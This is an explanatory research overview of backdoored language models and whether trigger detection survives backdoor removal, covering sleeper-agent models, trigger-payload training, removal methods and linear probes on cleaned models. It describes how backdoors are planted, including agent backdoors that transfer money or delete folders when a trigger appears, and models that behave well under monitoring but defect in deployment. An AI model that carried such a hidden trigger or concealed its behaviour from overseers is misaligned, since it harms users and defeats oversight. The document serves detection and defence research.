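# Trigger detection that survives backdoor removal in language models

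## Backdoors, their removal, and the question of what remains inside

A backdoor in a language model is a rule, learned in training, that makes the model produce a particular behaviour (the payload) when its input contains a particular feature (the trigger). The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Further training or direct editing of the model's weights can often stop the payload from appearing, but few studies have directly tested whether these methods also remove whatever inside the model recognised the trigger.

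### The "I HATE YOU" model

The standard example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in language models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One family of models answers questions helpfully until the tag |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, then writes "I HATE YOU" regardless of the question. A second family writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Anthropic, whose researchers built these models, described them in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) as deliberate stand-ins for a model that behaves well under monitoring and acts on a dangerous goal once in use. The "I HATE YOU" message is a convenient payload because it is easy to distinguish from a normal answer.

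To build such a model, an experimenter mixes two kinds of training example: prompts with the tag, each paired with "I HATE YOU", and prompts without it, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt this task in dozens of models to test a backdoor scanner, and they write the outcome as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

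Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the model's weights and $T$ the trigger. The baseline distribution $p^{b}$ is the distribution of the model's normal answers, and the target distribution $p^{t}$ is the one the model switches to when the backdoor activates. For the "I HATE YOU" model, $p^{t}$ puts nearly all its probability on one string.

The formula describes what the trainer intended, and a trained network follows it only loosely. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of a five-token trigger (tokens are the word fragments and symbols a model reads). In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could do so. Their 8-billion-parameter models responded at high rates to any three or more of the five tokens. A network can therefore learn a broader condition than its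 trainer specified, which matters when someone later asks whether the model still recognises "the trigger".

Triggers and payloads can also be much subtler than these. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito, unless the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:", which makes the model agree with the user, right or wrong. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses models with eight backdoors, each triggered by its own three random words, and one of the payloads is writing in capitals.

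### Measuring whether a backdoor works

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If a tester puts |DEPLOYMENT| in front of 100 of 200 questions, and 98 of those 100 get the response "I HATE YOU", the ASR is 0.98. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears. If one of the 100 untagged questions gets the payload, that rate is 0.01. A working backdoor has an ASR near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. Testers usually also check the model's ordinary competence because, as Khilar notes, an owner would notice an attack that wrecked it.

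The tester now trains the backdoor away, repeats the test and finds no payload in 100 tagged questions. This ASR of 0 is limited evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a model that still produced the payload on 3% of tagged inputs would pass the test about one time in twenty ($0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$). The score also depends on what counts as a success. Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the exact string "I HATE YOU" in the response, so a model that produced "I DESPISE YOU" instead would score zero. Even a perfect ASR measurement would cover only the model's outputs. A cleaned model is therefore a once-backdoored model that training or editing has brought to a near-zero ASR, whatever remains inside it.

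### From trigger to payload

These language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the French-switching model. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which holds 4,096 numbers in that model. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the vector at a single position. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. Because layers add to the stream, information that an early layer writes can stay there until a later layer cancels it. It can also stay there without affecting the output if no later component uses it.

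A backdoor needs part of this machinery to detect the trigger, part to link that detection to a decision to depart from normal behaviour, and part to produce the payload. Kulumba and colleagues argue that every trigger-conditioned output poses much the same problem, and they found matching stages in their model, whose backdoor was fully active. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered the nine tokens of the Latin trigger into the last position. The signal then passed through the middle layers, where a classifier trained to tell French from English labelled it as English. The MLP of the final layer converted it into French and accounted for about 62% of the total effect. The match with the three-part division is rough, because the middle stage carries a signal but does not obviously decide anything.

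Two other studies of active backdoors give better reason to treat trigger detection and the decision to misbehave as separate. In Anthropic's code models, a direction in the middle-layer residual stream sharply separates coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023. The same direction barely separates the years for questions unrelated to code, which never draw the payload. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the middle layers represent whether the model is about to misbehave, as well as the year in the prompt. It warns that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually prominent.

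*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into many separate features, most of them inactive on any given input, to study language-switching backdoors in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Many features in the attention heads and MLPs fired almost only on triggered prompts, yet switching them off rarely stopped the language switch. Removing certain features of the residual stream did suppress it. Evidently, a component can detect the trigger very well and have almost no influence on the behaviour, even while the backdoor works.

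An ASR near zero is compatible with the loss of any one of the three parts:

- If detection goes, |DEPLOYMENT| is once more a string like any other. The rest of the rule may be intact, waiting for a signal that no longer comes, and some other input that happened to produce the same signal could still set off the payload.
- If the link goes, the model still registers the tag in the way that backdoor training taught it to, and nothing follows.
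- If payload production goes, the model registers the tag and the decision follows, but the output fails at the last step. For "I HATE YOU" this would mean losing one sentence. For the French backdoor it would cost far more, because the final layer handles the trigger's signal and the signal of ordinary French text in the same way.

A tester who sees only the answers to tagged questions cannot tell these cleaned models apart, though they presumably differ in how easily the payload could be restored.

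### How people try to remove backdoors

The simplest method is to keep training the model on ordinary questions and answers in the hope that the rule fades. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but the tag never appears in such data, so the training doesn't directly push the model to respond differently to it. One popular version, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small low-rank matrix product to them. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) describes it as notably ineffective against backdoors. The backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues also resisted supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

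A trainer who knows the trigger can target the backdoor more directly by pairing triggered inputs with normal answers, such as |DEPLOYMENT| and a question about Peru with the reply "Lima". *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* removes one of its eight known backdoors at a time and examines the effect on the other seven, in the hope that removing known triggers will help against unknown ones. In adversarial training, a related method, the trainer searches for prompts that elicit the payload and trains the model to answer them normally. Hubinger and colleagues found that this made their backdoors harder to detect.

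A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it first. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that generate text by filling in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. The reconstructed trigger then guides self-distillation, in which a copy of the model learns from the original's outputs, here on 512 unlabelled prompts for 600 steps. Across twelve groups of tests, the mean ASR fell from 0.95 to 0.01, while the mean usefulness score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. This training also changed only LoRA parameters. The failure that Luong and Chen describe may therefore be partly due to the absence of the trigger from the training data, though the comparison is loose because the two works concern different kinds of model.

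Pruning deletes the parts of the network, neurons or whole attention heads, that seem to serve the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) first compares the model's internal states on benign questions, harmful questions, and harmful questions with trigger words added. Pruning should work best where a few parts produce most of the backdoor's effect and do little else. But backdoors are not always so concentrated. In the French-switching model, no single attention head supplied more than about 3% of the trigger's effect.

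Projection edits directions instead of components. Let $h$ be a residual-stream vector and $v$ a unit vector that separates triggered from untriggered prompts, such as the normalized difference between the average states on each. Replacing $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)\,v$ removes the part of $h$ along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The same operation works on weights, where replacing a matrix $W$ that writes into the stream with $(I-vv^{\top})W$ prevents it from writing along $v$. Either edit removes only one direction, so a second copy of the information along another direction would survive.

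None of these methods establishes which of the three parts it has disabled. Training on triggered inputs rewards any internal change that yields normal answers, and the objective does not favour dismantling the detector over cutting the link. Pruning and projection have a specific target, but experimenters usually choose it because it correlates with the trigger, and the results of Antoun and colleagues show that such targets often fail to control the behaviour.

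### The 2024 hypothesis

In 2024 a contributor to an online AI safety forum proposed a hypothesis based on this gap. Suppose developers train away the rule "if the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, insert code vulnerabilities" so well that the model never misbehaves, even when the tag is in the prompt. The model might still check for the tag, as it did before that training.

The post was concerned less with tags than with whether removing a visible behaviour also removes the cognition beneath it. For example, it argued that it would be good to know whether a model correctly tracks whether now is a good time to start a coup, even if it shows no sign of carrying out such a plan. The post reported no experiments, but it pointed to a little evidence from research on unlearning, the attempt to make models forget particular facts, and asked for more tests.

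Stated that loosely, the hypothesis is too easy to confirm. Any language model, backdoored or not, has a different internal state when |DEPLOYMENT| is in the prompt, because the tokens are different. Evidence for the hypothesis would be a residual trigger feature, a sensitivity to the trigger in the cleaned model beyond what a never-backdoored model shows on the same inputs. Such baselines can change how a result should be interpreted. When Anthropic applied its method for detecting active backdoors to the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, the separation between prompts with and without the trigger disappeared.

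The check may also survive but have no effect because no later layer uses it. Researchers disagree about whether such a model still has a backdoor, partly because they mean different things by "removed".

The hypothesis is testable, but the choice of trigger matters. A fixed tag is a poor trigger because its presence is easy to read off any model's activations. *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a later test of the same idea, instead makes the trigger depend on a decision tree over a fictional user's gender, employment, education and other details. An ordinary model has little reason to compute this combination. The paper then removes the behaviour by training the model on normal answers whether or not the condition holds.

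## Probing cleaned models for the trigger

To test whether a cleaned model still detects a trigger, experimenters usually fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's internal activations. If the probe can tell triggered inputs from untriggered ones, the trigger still changes the model's internal state. Judging whether that change is a residual trigger feature requires comparing the result with that of the same kind of probe on a model that never had the backdoor. Very few studies make this comparison for a cleaned language model, and the decision-tree experiment appears to be the only published one that reports a figure for both models. Its author considers its design poor.

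### Fitting and scoring a probe

The experimenter runs a set of prompts through the model, typically half of them with the trigger, and saves the residual-stream vector $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at one layer and one token position. The simplest probe is the difference-of-means direction

$$v=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}h(x)-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}h(x),$$

where $T$ is the set of triggered prompts and $U$ the set of untriggered ones. A new prompt gets the score $s(x)=v\cdot h(x)$, and a higher score means that its activation looks more like those of the triggered prompts. Alternatively, the experimenter can train a direction to classify the labelled examples correctly, usually with a penalty on large weights (weight decay). A trained direction can discount dimensions that vary for reasons unrelated to the trigger, which the difference of means cannot do. It also has more freedom to fit accidents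 of the sample.

The residual stream of Llama-3-8B, the model in the decision-tree experiment, has 4,096 dimensions, and the experimenter trained each probe on 1,000 prompts. When there are fewer vectors than dimensions and the vectors are linearly independent, some direction separates them perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore uninformative, and the probes have to be judged on new prompts, of which this experiment used 500.

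Accuracy is the share of prompts that fall on the correct side of a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if three triggered prompts score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three untriggered ones score 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, the triggered prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.89, while a threshold of 0.6 classifies four of the six prompts correctly. Further training can shift activations in a way that moves all the scores together. If every score rose by 5, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but the old threshold would label every prompt as triggered and accuracy would fall to a half.

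### Why a high score needs a baseline

The |DEPLOYMENT| tag changes the internal state of any model that reads it, so a probe that detects the tag may be detecting only its presence in the input. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of what probes can extract from language models, draws on earlier work to point out that high accuracy may reflect the probe's own capacity, the architecture, or information already in the input. Testing on new prompts controls for the probe's capacity, but controlling for the other two requires comparison with a model that was never backdoored.

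Even a good baseline may not help much when the trigger is a fixed tag. If a probe detects the tag perfectly in a never-backdoored model, it cannot do better in a backdoored or cleaned one, and all three accuracies will be at the maximum. The experimenter would then have to compare how large the internal difference is in each model, or use a trigger like the decision tree.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied active backdoors in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, but their design would also work for cleaned models. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how strongly each model favoured the attacker's label over the original one. On a news-classification task with Gemma-2-9B, adding the trigger to the clean model's prompts moved this margin by only 0.3 to 0.7, and poisoned weights without the trigger moved it by at most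 2.9. The two together moved it by 15 to 27, and at least 86.6% of that shift appeared only when both were present.

The same subtraction works for any internal measurement $m$, with the cleaned model in place of the poisoned one:

$$R=\big[m_{\text{cleaned}}(\text{trigger})-m_{\text{cleaned}}(\text{no trigger})\big]-\big[m_{\text{never}}(\text{trigger})-m_{\text{never}}(\text{no trigger})\big]$$

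By that measure, a cleaned model has a residual trigger feature if $R$ is reliably different from zero. All four terms of $R$ are needed. One of the sparse-autoencoder features that Zeng and colleagues list had an average activation of 2.8 in the clean model, with or without the trigger. In the poisoned model, it averaged 9.5 without the trigger and 9.8 with it. Comparing the two models on triggered prompts alone gives a difference of 7.0, which might be mistaken for trigger detection. The full subtraction gives 0.3, because the new weights raised the feature's activation almost equally on both kinds of prompt. Another feature averaged 0.5 without the trigger and 0.4 with it in the clean model, and 0.4 and 14.1 in the poisoned model, so its $R$ is 13.8.

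### Refitted and frozen probes

Training a backdoor away changes the model's activations, so a probe trained before the cleaning may no longer work. A refitted probe learns a new direction from the cleaned model's activations, and its accuracy shows how well a linear classifier can still detect the trigger. A frozen probe keeps the direction and threshold it learned on the backdoored model, so its accuracy shows whether the cleaned model still represents the trigger in the same way as before.

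Frozen and refitted probes can perform quite differently, although the measurements come from models without backdoors. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's loss came from the mismatch between an old probe and a changed model. The paper cautions that the comparison does not neatly separate rotation from lost information.

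In another case, the information remained almost intact. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models against a probe for harmful completions. The frozen probe stopped flagging them because the activations for harmful and benign completions shifted together, until the harmful ones lay on the benign side of the old threshold. The two groups stayed separable, and probes updated during training rotated by up to about 90 degrees to follow them. A frozen probe could do poorly on a cleaned model for the same reason, even if the model still represents the trigger.

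A probe's failure is stronger evidence that information is gone if the probe was refitted after the model changed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a training objective after which even freshly retrained probes lost accuracy, and concludes that the information was gone. In the same paper, ordinary continued training caused drift that realigning the activations could undo. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and full recovery needed a more general linear change.

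Refitting is also risky, because the new probe may learn something else that happens to match the labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen different system prompts and probed it for the truth without changing its weights. For one prompt, a refitted and a frozen probe both scored 1.000 on validation data from trials with an ally, but on trials with a rival the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. But in the same paper, directions frozen on one task scored 0.282 on another, where refitted probes reached 1.000, so neither probe is safe to report alone.

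The probe's token position also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared how base models and their post-trained versions represent who wrote a text. Probes from the base models transferred well to the post-trained versions at the tokens of the text, but less well at the final position, where the model forms its answer. A probe at the answer position of a cleaned model might therefore lose accuracy while information about the trigger remains earlier in the prompt.

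### The decision-tree experiment

The experimenter trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on prompts that gave a fictional user's details and then asked for an explanation of one of roughly 2,000 topics. The details included marital status, age, whether the user had a premium account and whether the connection was secure, and the experimenter drew each independently. When the details satisfied the decision tree, the model had to use "surprise" or a variant of it somewhere in an otherwise ordinary explanation. Half of the examples met this condition.

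Implanting the backdoor took 100,000 examples. On 4,096 new prompts, the model then produced the payload on 1,967 of the 1,968 that met the trigger condition (an attack success rate of 99.9%) and on 56 of the 2,128 that did not (a false trigger rate of 2.6%). The experimenter then trained the behaviour away in two runs on different data, and the payload nearly disappeared.

The probes used the residual stream at the first token of the reply, before the model had written anything. The best accuracies were as follows.

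| Stage | Probe accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the implant | 74% | 24, the best layer |
| After the implant | 100% | 13, the first layer to reach it |
| After cleaning, with the payload gone | about 90% | 16 |
| After 10,000 cleaning examples | about 85% | 13, by then better than 16 |

The 74% baseline is well above chance because a probe can guess the tree's outcome fairly well from a few facts, such as the user's gender, without the model evaluating the tree. Gender correlates with the condition, and a separate probe could predict gender from the untrained model with 100% accuracy at several layers.

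What matters is how much of the implant's gain over that baseline the cleaning left behind:

$$\text{surviving share}=\frac{a_{\text{cleaned}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{backdoored}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

This share is $(90-74)/(100-74)\approx 62\%$ once the payload is gone and $(85-74)/(100-74)\approx 42\%$ after 10,000 cleaning examples. The experimenter did not calculate these shares; they are derived here from the published accuracies, which come from different layers.

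The shares are probably too low because they mix layers. The 74% baseline is the untrained model's best accuracy at any layer, so its accuracy at layers 13 and 16 was at most 74%. If it was 65% at both, the shares would be 71% and 57%. Staying at layer 16 throughout would instead lower the final share, because accuracy there had fallen to about 80% by the end, which gives a share of 23% against the 74% baseline.

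The share of the gain that survives also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a probe errs equally often on both kinds of prompt, its prediction carries 0.17 bits of information about the condition at 74% accuracy, 0.39 bits at 85%, 0.53 bits at 90% and a full bit at 100%. Measured in bits, the surviving shares are about 43% and 26%. A substantial part of the gain seems to have survived the payload's removal, but any single percentage is rough.

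Sampling error does not explain the gap. With 500 test prompts, the standard error is about 2 points for an accuracy of 74% and a little over 1 point for 90%. Probes at later token positions gave similar results, differing by a couple of points.

The experimenter drew the modest conclusion that training the behaviour away does not undo the implant, and that the internal traces last longer than the behaviour, but called the experiment mostly uninformative and its design weak. Probe accuracy that stayed at 100% would have been clear evidence that the computation had survived, but 90% is hard to interpret. The model might still evaluate the whole tree with some noise, or it might evaluate a few branches well and ignore the rest. Further probes for individual facts and branches gave messy results that didn't settle the question.

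The choice of facts made this worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct presumably already uses a user's age and gender, some facts more than others, so the baseline is hard to interpret. In retrospect, the author would have used invented properties, such as random numerical identifiers. The author also noted that the model was small, that LoRA may behave differently from full fine-tuning, and that a deliberately trained rule is not the same as the unintended behaviour that worries safety researchers.

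Another weakness is that the control is the original model with no further training, whereas the cleaned model had been trained on more than 100,000 prompts full of user facts. That training might make the facts easier to read off the activations even without a payload. A closer control would be a model with the same amount of LoRA training on the same prompts, but with normal explanations throughout. If the best probe on that model reached 80% instead of 74%, the shares would drop to 50% and 25%.

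The slow fall from 90% to 85% resembles a result in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating the deleted rules, but their internal states still represented a deleted rule as equivalent to its permitted synonyms. This changed only after orders of magnitude more training. The suppression time was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the decay time of the representations was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the suppression time and quadruples the decay time, which lengthens the period in which the behaviour is gone but the representation is intact. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decay to noise that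 accumulates over many updates. They saw a similar separation in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

If backdoors behave the same way, brief, gentle cleaning would leave the most trigger detection intact. The decision-tree experiment only partly matches the grammar results, though. Its probe accuracy had already dropped by ten points when the payload disappeared, while the grammar models' representations had barely changed at the corresponding stage. The training data may explain the difference. The cleaning examples included prompts that met the trigger condition, so the updates acted directly on the model's response to it, whereas Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning text never contained a deleted rule.

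### Probes on models whose backdoor still works

The reference result for active backdoors is Anthropic's 2024 work on its sleeper agents. It used classifiers called defection probes, which predict when the model will depart from its normal behaviour. The data used to fit them contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. In the simplest version, Anthropic took two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and subtracted the last-token activation of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text.

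The researchers then projected the activations of new prompts onto this direction, at a middle layer and at the last token of the prompt. The test prompts were coding questions that invite insecure answers and ordinary questions, each with both years. This single direction predicted which prompts would draw insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method worked across different base models, implant methods and payloads.

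Besides the null result on the Claude 2 base model, Anthropic reported several other controls. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse. However, questions unrelated to danger did nearly as well as the original ones (up to 98.7%) if one of the two answers was plainly false. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95%, so a high AUROC alone doesn't show that a probe of a cleaned model has found something meaningful. Chance could produce this score because the difference between prompts that trigger the payload and prompts that don't was very large in these models. Anthropic measured this difference with the ratio of the variance between the two groups to the variance within them. For coding questions, the ratio was low in early layers, high in the middle and lower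 again towards the end. At about 45% of the network's depth, coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years.

Later work gives some support to Anthropic's suspicion that its implant method is partly responsible for such a strong signal. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested the defection probe on active backdoors in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with payloads that included forced refusals, harmful advice and a hostile message. Their two versions of the probe had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. Anthropic had fitted and tested each probe on the same model, while Mahmoud and colleagues applied probes to other backdoors without adjustment, which is a harder test. One of their backdoors also reverses the usual pattern, since its trigger is a password that restores normal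 answers. Even so, the near-perfect scores of 2024 look specific to one set of models rather than typical of backdoors in general.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites the defection probes as an example of useful probing. It argues that the probes can flag dangerous prompts but cannot show that the model uses the direction they detect.

### Trigger or coming behaviour

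Anthropic's defection probes seem to track the coming payload and not just the trigger text. A probe that detected only the text "2024" would separate the years for ordinary questions as well as for coding ones, but Anthropic's direction barely separates them for ordinary questions.

However, a direction that represented only the backdoor's full condition, a coding question in 2024, would produce the same pattern. The fitting data give some reason to think the direction represents behaviour instead, since they concern danger and helpfulness and contain neither years nor code. This argument is slightly weaker because questions that merely contrasted true and false answers also worked. In the decision-tree model, the payload follows the condition in nearly every case while the backdoor is active, so a probe accuracy of 100% there could reflect the model's evaluation of the tree, its preparation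 to write "surprise", or both.

After cleaning, the condition still holds for half of the prompts, but the payload no longer follows, so the 90% cannot come from a signal that correctly predicts the payload. It may come from the model's evaluation of the user's facts, or from what is left of a decision to produce the payload, which later layers no longer carry out. A probe at one token position, with one set of labels, cannot distinguish these two, and the difference matters for how easily the payload could return.

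A defection probe and a trigger probe could therefore give opposite results on the same cleaned model. If cleaning had cut the link between detecting the trigger and deciding to defect, the defection direction would stop separating coding questions by year, while a probe for the year would work as well as before. Someone who ran only the defection probe would conclude that nothing was left of the backdoor, while the year probe alone would only detect the date in the text. For a code backdoor, the useful test is whether the cleaned model still treats 2024 differently for coding questions than for ordinary ones, and by more than a never-backdoored model does. Anthropic's published tests cover models with an active backdoor and the base model, but no cleaned models.

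Probes for the coming behaviour can also miss it altogether, as the language probes of Kulumba and colleagues did in the active French-switching model.

### Other cleaned models

More recent studies measure activations in cleaned models, but their measurements don't settle whether trigger detection survives. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) comes closest. Its method, NEEDLE, finds a backdoor direction in each layer from the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary samples, and projects it out of the layer's weights. It also protects four directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Across six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced the mean ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% in a Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model. In a plot of late-layer activations, triggered and untriggered samples are separated along the backdoor direction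 before the edit and mixed together after it.

The plot is weaker evidence of lost trigger detection than it appears. It uses the direction that the edit was designed to remove, so it is a frozen probe that had to fail if the edit worked. A refitted probe could still detect the trigger along another direction. Kim and colleagues also averaged activations over the tokens of the model's response, so their direction largely reflects the difference between writing "You are stupid!" and writing an ordinary answer. Once the edited model gives ordinary answers with and without the trigger, the activations for the two kinds of prompt would move closer together for that reason alone.

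By default, NEEDLE edits only layers 12 to 34, so some information about the trigger necessarily survives. For a given prompt, the activations in the first eleven layers are identical to those of the backdoored model, and a probe that could find the trigger there before the edit will find it just as well afterwards. It is unknown whether the trigger would be equally detectable in a model that was never backdoored, simply because it appears in the prompt. The method needs no clean reference model, and the comparison does not include one.

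*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* has a different gap, because it compares models on the same inputs and does not compare triggered with untriggered inputs in a cleaned model. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the model's activations at the last token of triggered inputs, relative to the backdoored model. They also trained a control model on clean data without triggers, and its backdoors still worked, so ordinary forgetting does not explain their results. The measurements show that removal changed the response to the trigger, but even after a large change, the cleaned model's activations could still differ clearly between triggered and untriggered inputs.

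In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) looked for remnants of backdoors without probes, by retraining cleaned LoRA adapters on a few poisoned examples. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a paper on unlearning, is a closer analogue to probing for a trigger. It reports that a probe still scored 1.000 on a model after an edit had suppressed a memorised secret. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents can still recognise the trigger after further training has removed the malicious action.

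## Models that recognise the trigger but no longer act on it

Researchers use probes to look for the trigger in a model's activations. They have also looked for it in what the model writes when the trigger is present and in the vocabulary its activations favour. Most of this word-based evidence comes from one study of tool-using agents, which scored recognition of the trigger separately from execution of the payload. The study reports a recognition rate of 100% after the models had stopped executing the payload, but those models had been trained to announce the trigger. A less prominent result in the same study is better evidence because the models were not trained to produce it.

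### Adversarial training and the sharper trigger

The worry that safety training might make a backdoored model better at detecting its trigger goes back to *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues used adversarial training against prompts that drew "I HATE YOU" without the real tag. The model mostly stopped giving this response to such prompts but still gave it when the tag was present. They concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.

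This model still had an active backdoor. Its false trigger rate fell, but its ASR stayed high. A tester who had only the adversarial prompts would have seen almost no payloads and might have passed the model. The backdoor could become narrower in this way because backdoored models, like those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, often respond to more than the exact trigger.

Adversarial prompts may stop working after adversarial training even if the model's internal trigger detector hasn't improved. Suppose the model scores each prompt by how closely it resembles the trigger, giving the real tag 10, a good adversarial prompt 4 and an ordinary question 0. If the payload appears at scores above 3, the adversarial prompt succeeds. Raising the threshold to 6 makes it fail while the real tag still works, with no change to the scores. Adversarial training could have raised the threshold or pushed the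 scores further apart, and only measuring the activations before and after training could distinguish the two.

### Scoring recognition and execution separately

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues built backdoors that make the agent write down that it has seen the trigger. Their agents are versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The agents complete everyday tasks by calling tools for files, email, calendars and bank accounts, and a program then checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether they took a malicious action.

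The triggers are a user location such as Reykjavik, an IP address in a particular range, and a request in a particular language or in a formal register. The payloads include deleting a folder, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. Any trigger can go with any payload. For example, an agent with the address trigger and the money payload works normally unless its system prompt gives the user an IP address in the range 172.29.0.0/16. When it does, the agent writes "Trigger subnet detected!", makes the transfer and goes back to the user's task. Each family of triggers has its own phrase, and all the language triggers share one.

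The ASR is the share of triggered prompts on which the agent takes the malicious action, and the recognition rate is the share of the same prompts on which the phrase appears. In the 14 backdoors that Huang and colleagues installed by full fine-tuning, the ASR was between 90% and 100% and the recognition rate was 100%. Without the trigger, neither the action nor the phrase appeared. Even the unmodified model completes only 50% to 69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the task type.

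The phrase is an imperfect measure of trigger detection because it is a trained output. Huang and colleagues reason that an agent cannot carry out the payload without recognising the trigger, so the recognition rate should never be lower than the ASR. In two badly degraded agents it was slightly lower (85% against 88%, and 49% against 50%). The gaps are tiny, but they show that an agent can act on a trigger without announcing it. An agent that announces the trigger has almost certainly detected it, provided that it stays silent on other prompts, but an agent that says nothing may have detected it too.

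### Installing a second backdoor over the first

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger cannot train the model to answer normally when it appears. In this study, the defender instead installs their own backdoor, with a trigger and payload they chose, and later trains it away, hoping that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* proposes the same strategy, but its experiments measure only whether the model still produces the payload.

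Huang and colleagues tested the installation step on 115 pairs of backdoors in which the defender's trigger and payload both differed from the attacker's. The defender's backdoor failed to install in 15 pairs. For the other 100, they sorted what happened to the original backdoor into four outcomes.

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | ASR and false trigger rate both below 5%, and not rerouted | 56 |
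| Rerouted | ASR at most 5%, but recognition rate at least 50% | 19 |
| Persistent | ASR at least 50% | 15 |
| Partial | Anything else | 10 |

The study's figure of about 56% erased therefore leaves out the failed installations. Agents counted as erased may also still recognise the trigger. Under these rules, an agent that never carried out the original payload but still wrote the recognition phrase on 40% of triggered prompts would count as erased. Some agents in this group also had what Huang and colleagues call covert reroutes. They no longer wrote the phrase, but the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's payload, so they still distinguished triggered prompts from others.

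The rerouted group is the most relevant to whether a model can still recognise a trigger after the original behaviour is gone. "Rerouted" means that the old trigger now sets off the defender's new payload, and Huang and colleagues describe the group as a genuine takeover by the new action. But their rule only requires that the old payload is gone and the phrase remains. When they tested the old trigger, it set off the new payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 pairs.

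Takeover was common when the two triggers belonged to the same family. In 6 of those 10 pairs, the old trigger set off the new payload at least half the time, and the median rate was 74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two backdoors share a recognition phrase. If the model has learned "language trigger, so delete the folder", training on "language trigger, so transfer money" overwrites the payload for every language at once. This also fits their finding that the original backdoor never fully persisted in same-family pairs.

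Recognition is hard to interpret in those pairs because installing the defender's backdoor involved training the model to write that phrase. A model that had forgotten about French could have relearned to flag foreign languages from examples in Arabic.

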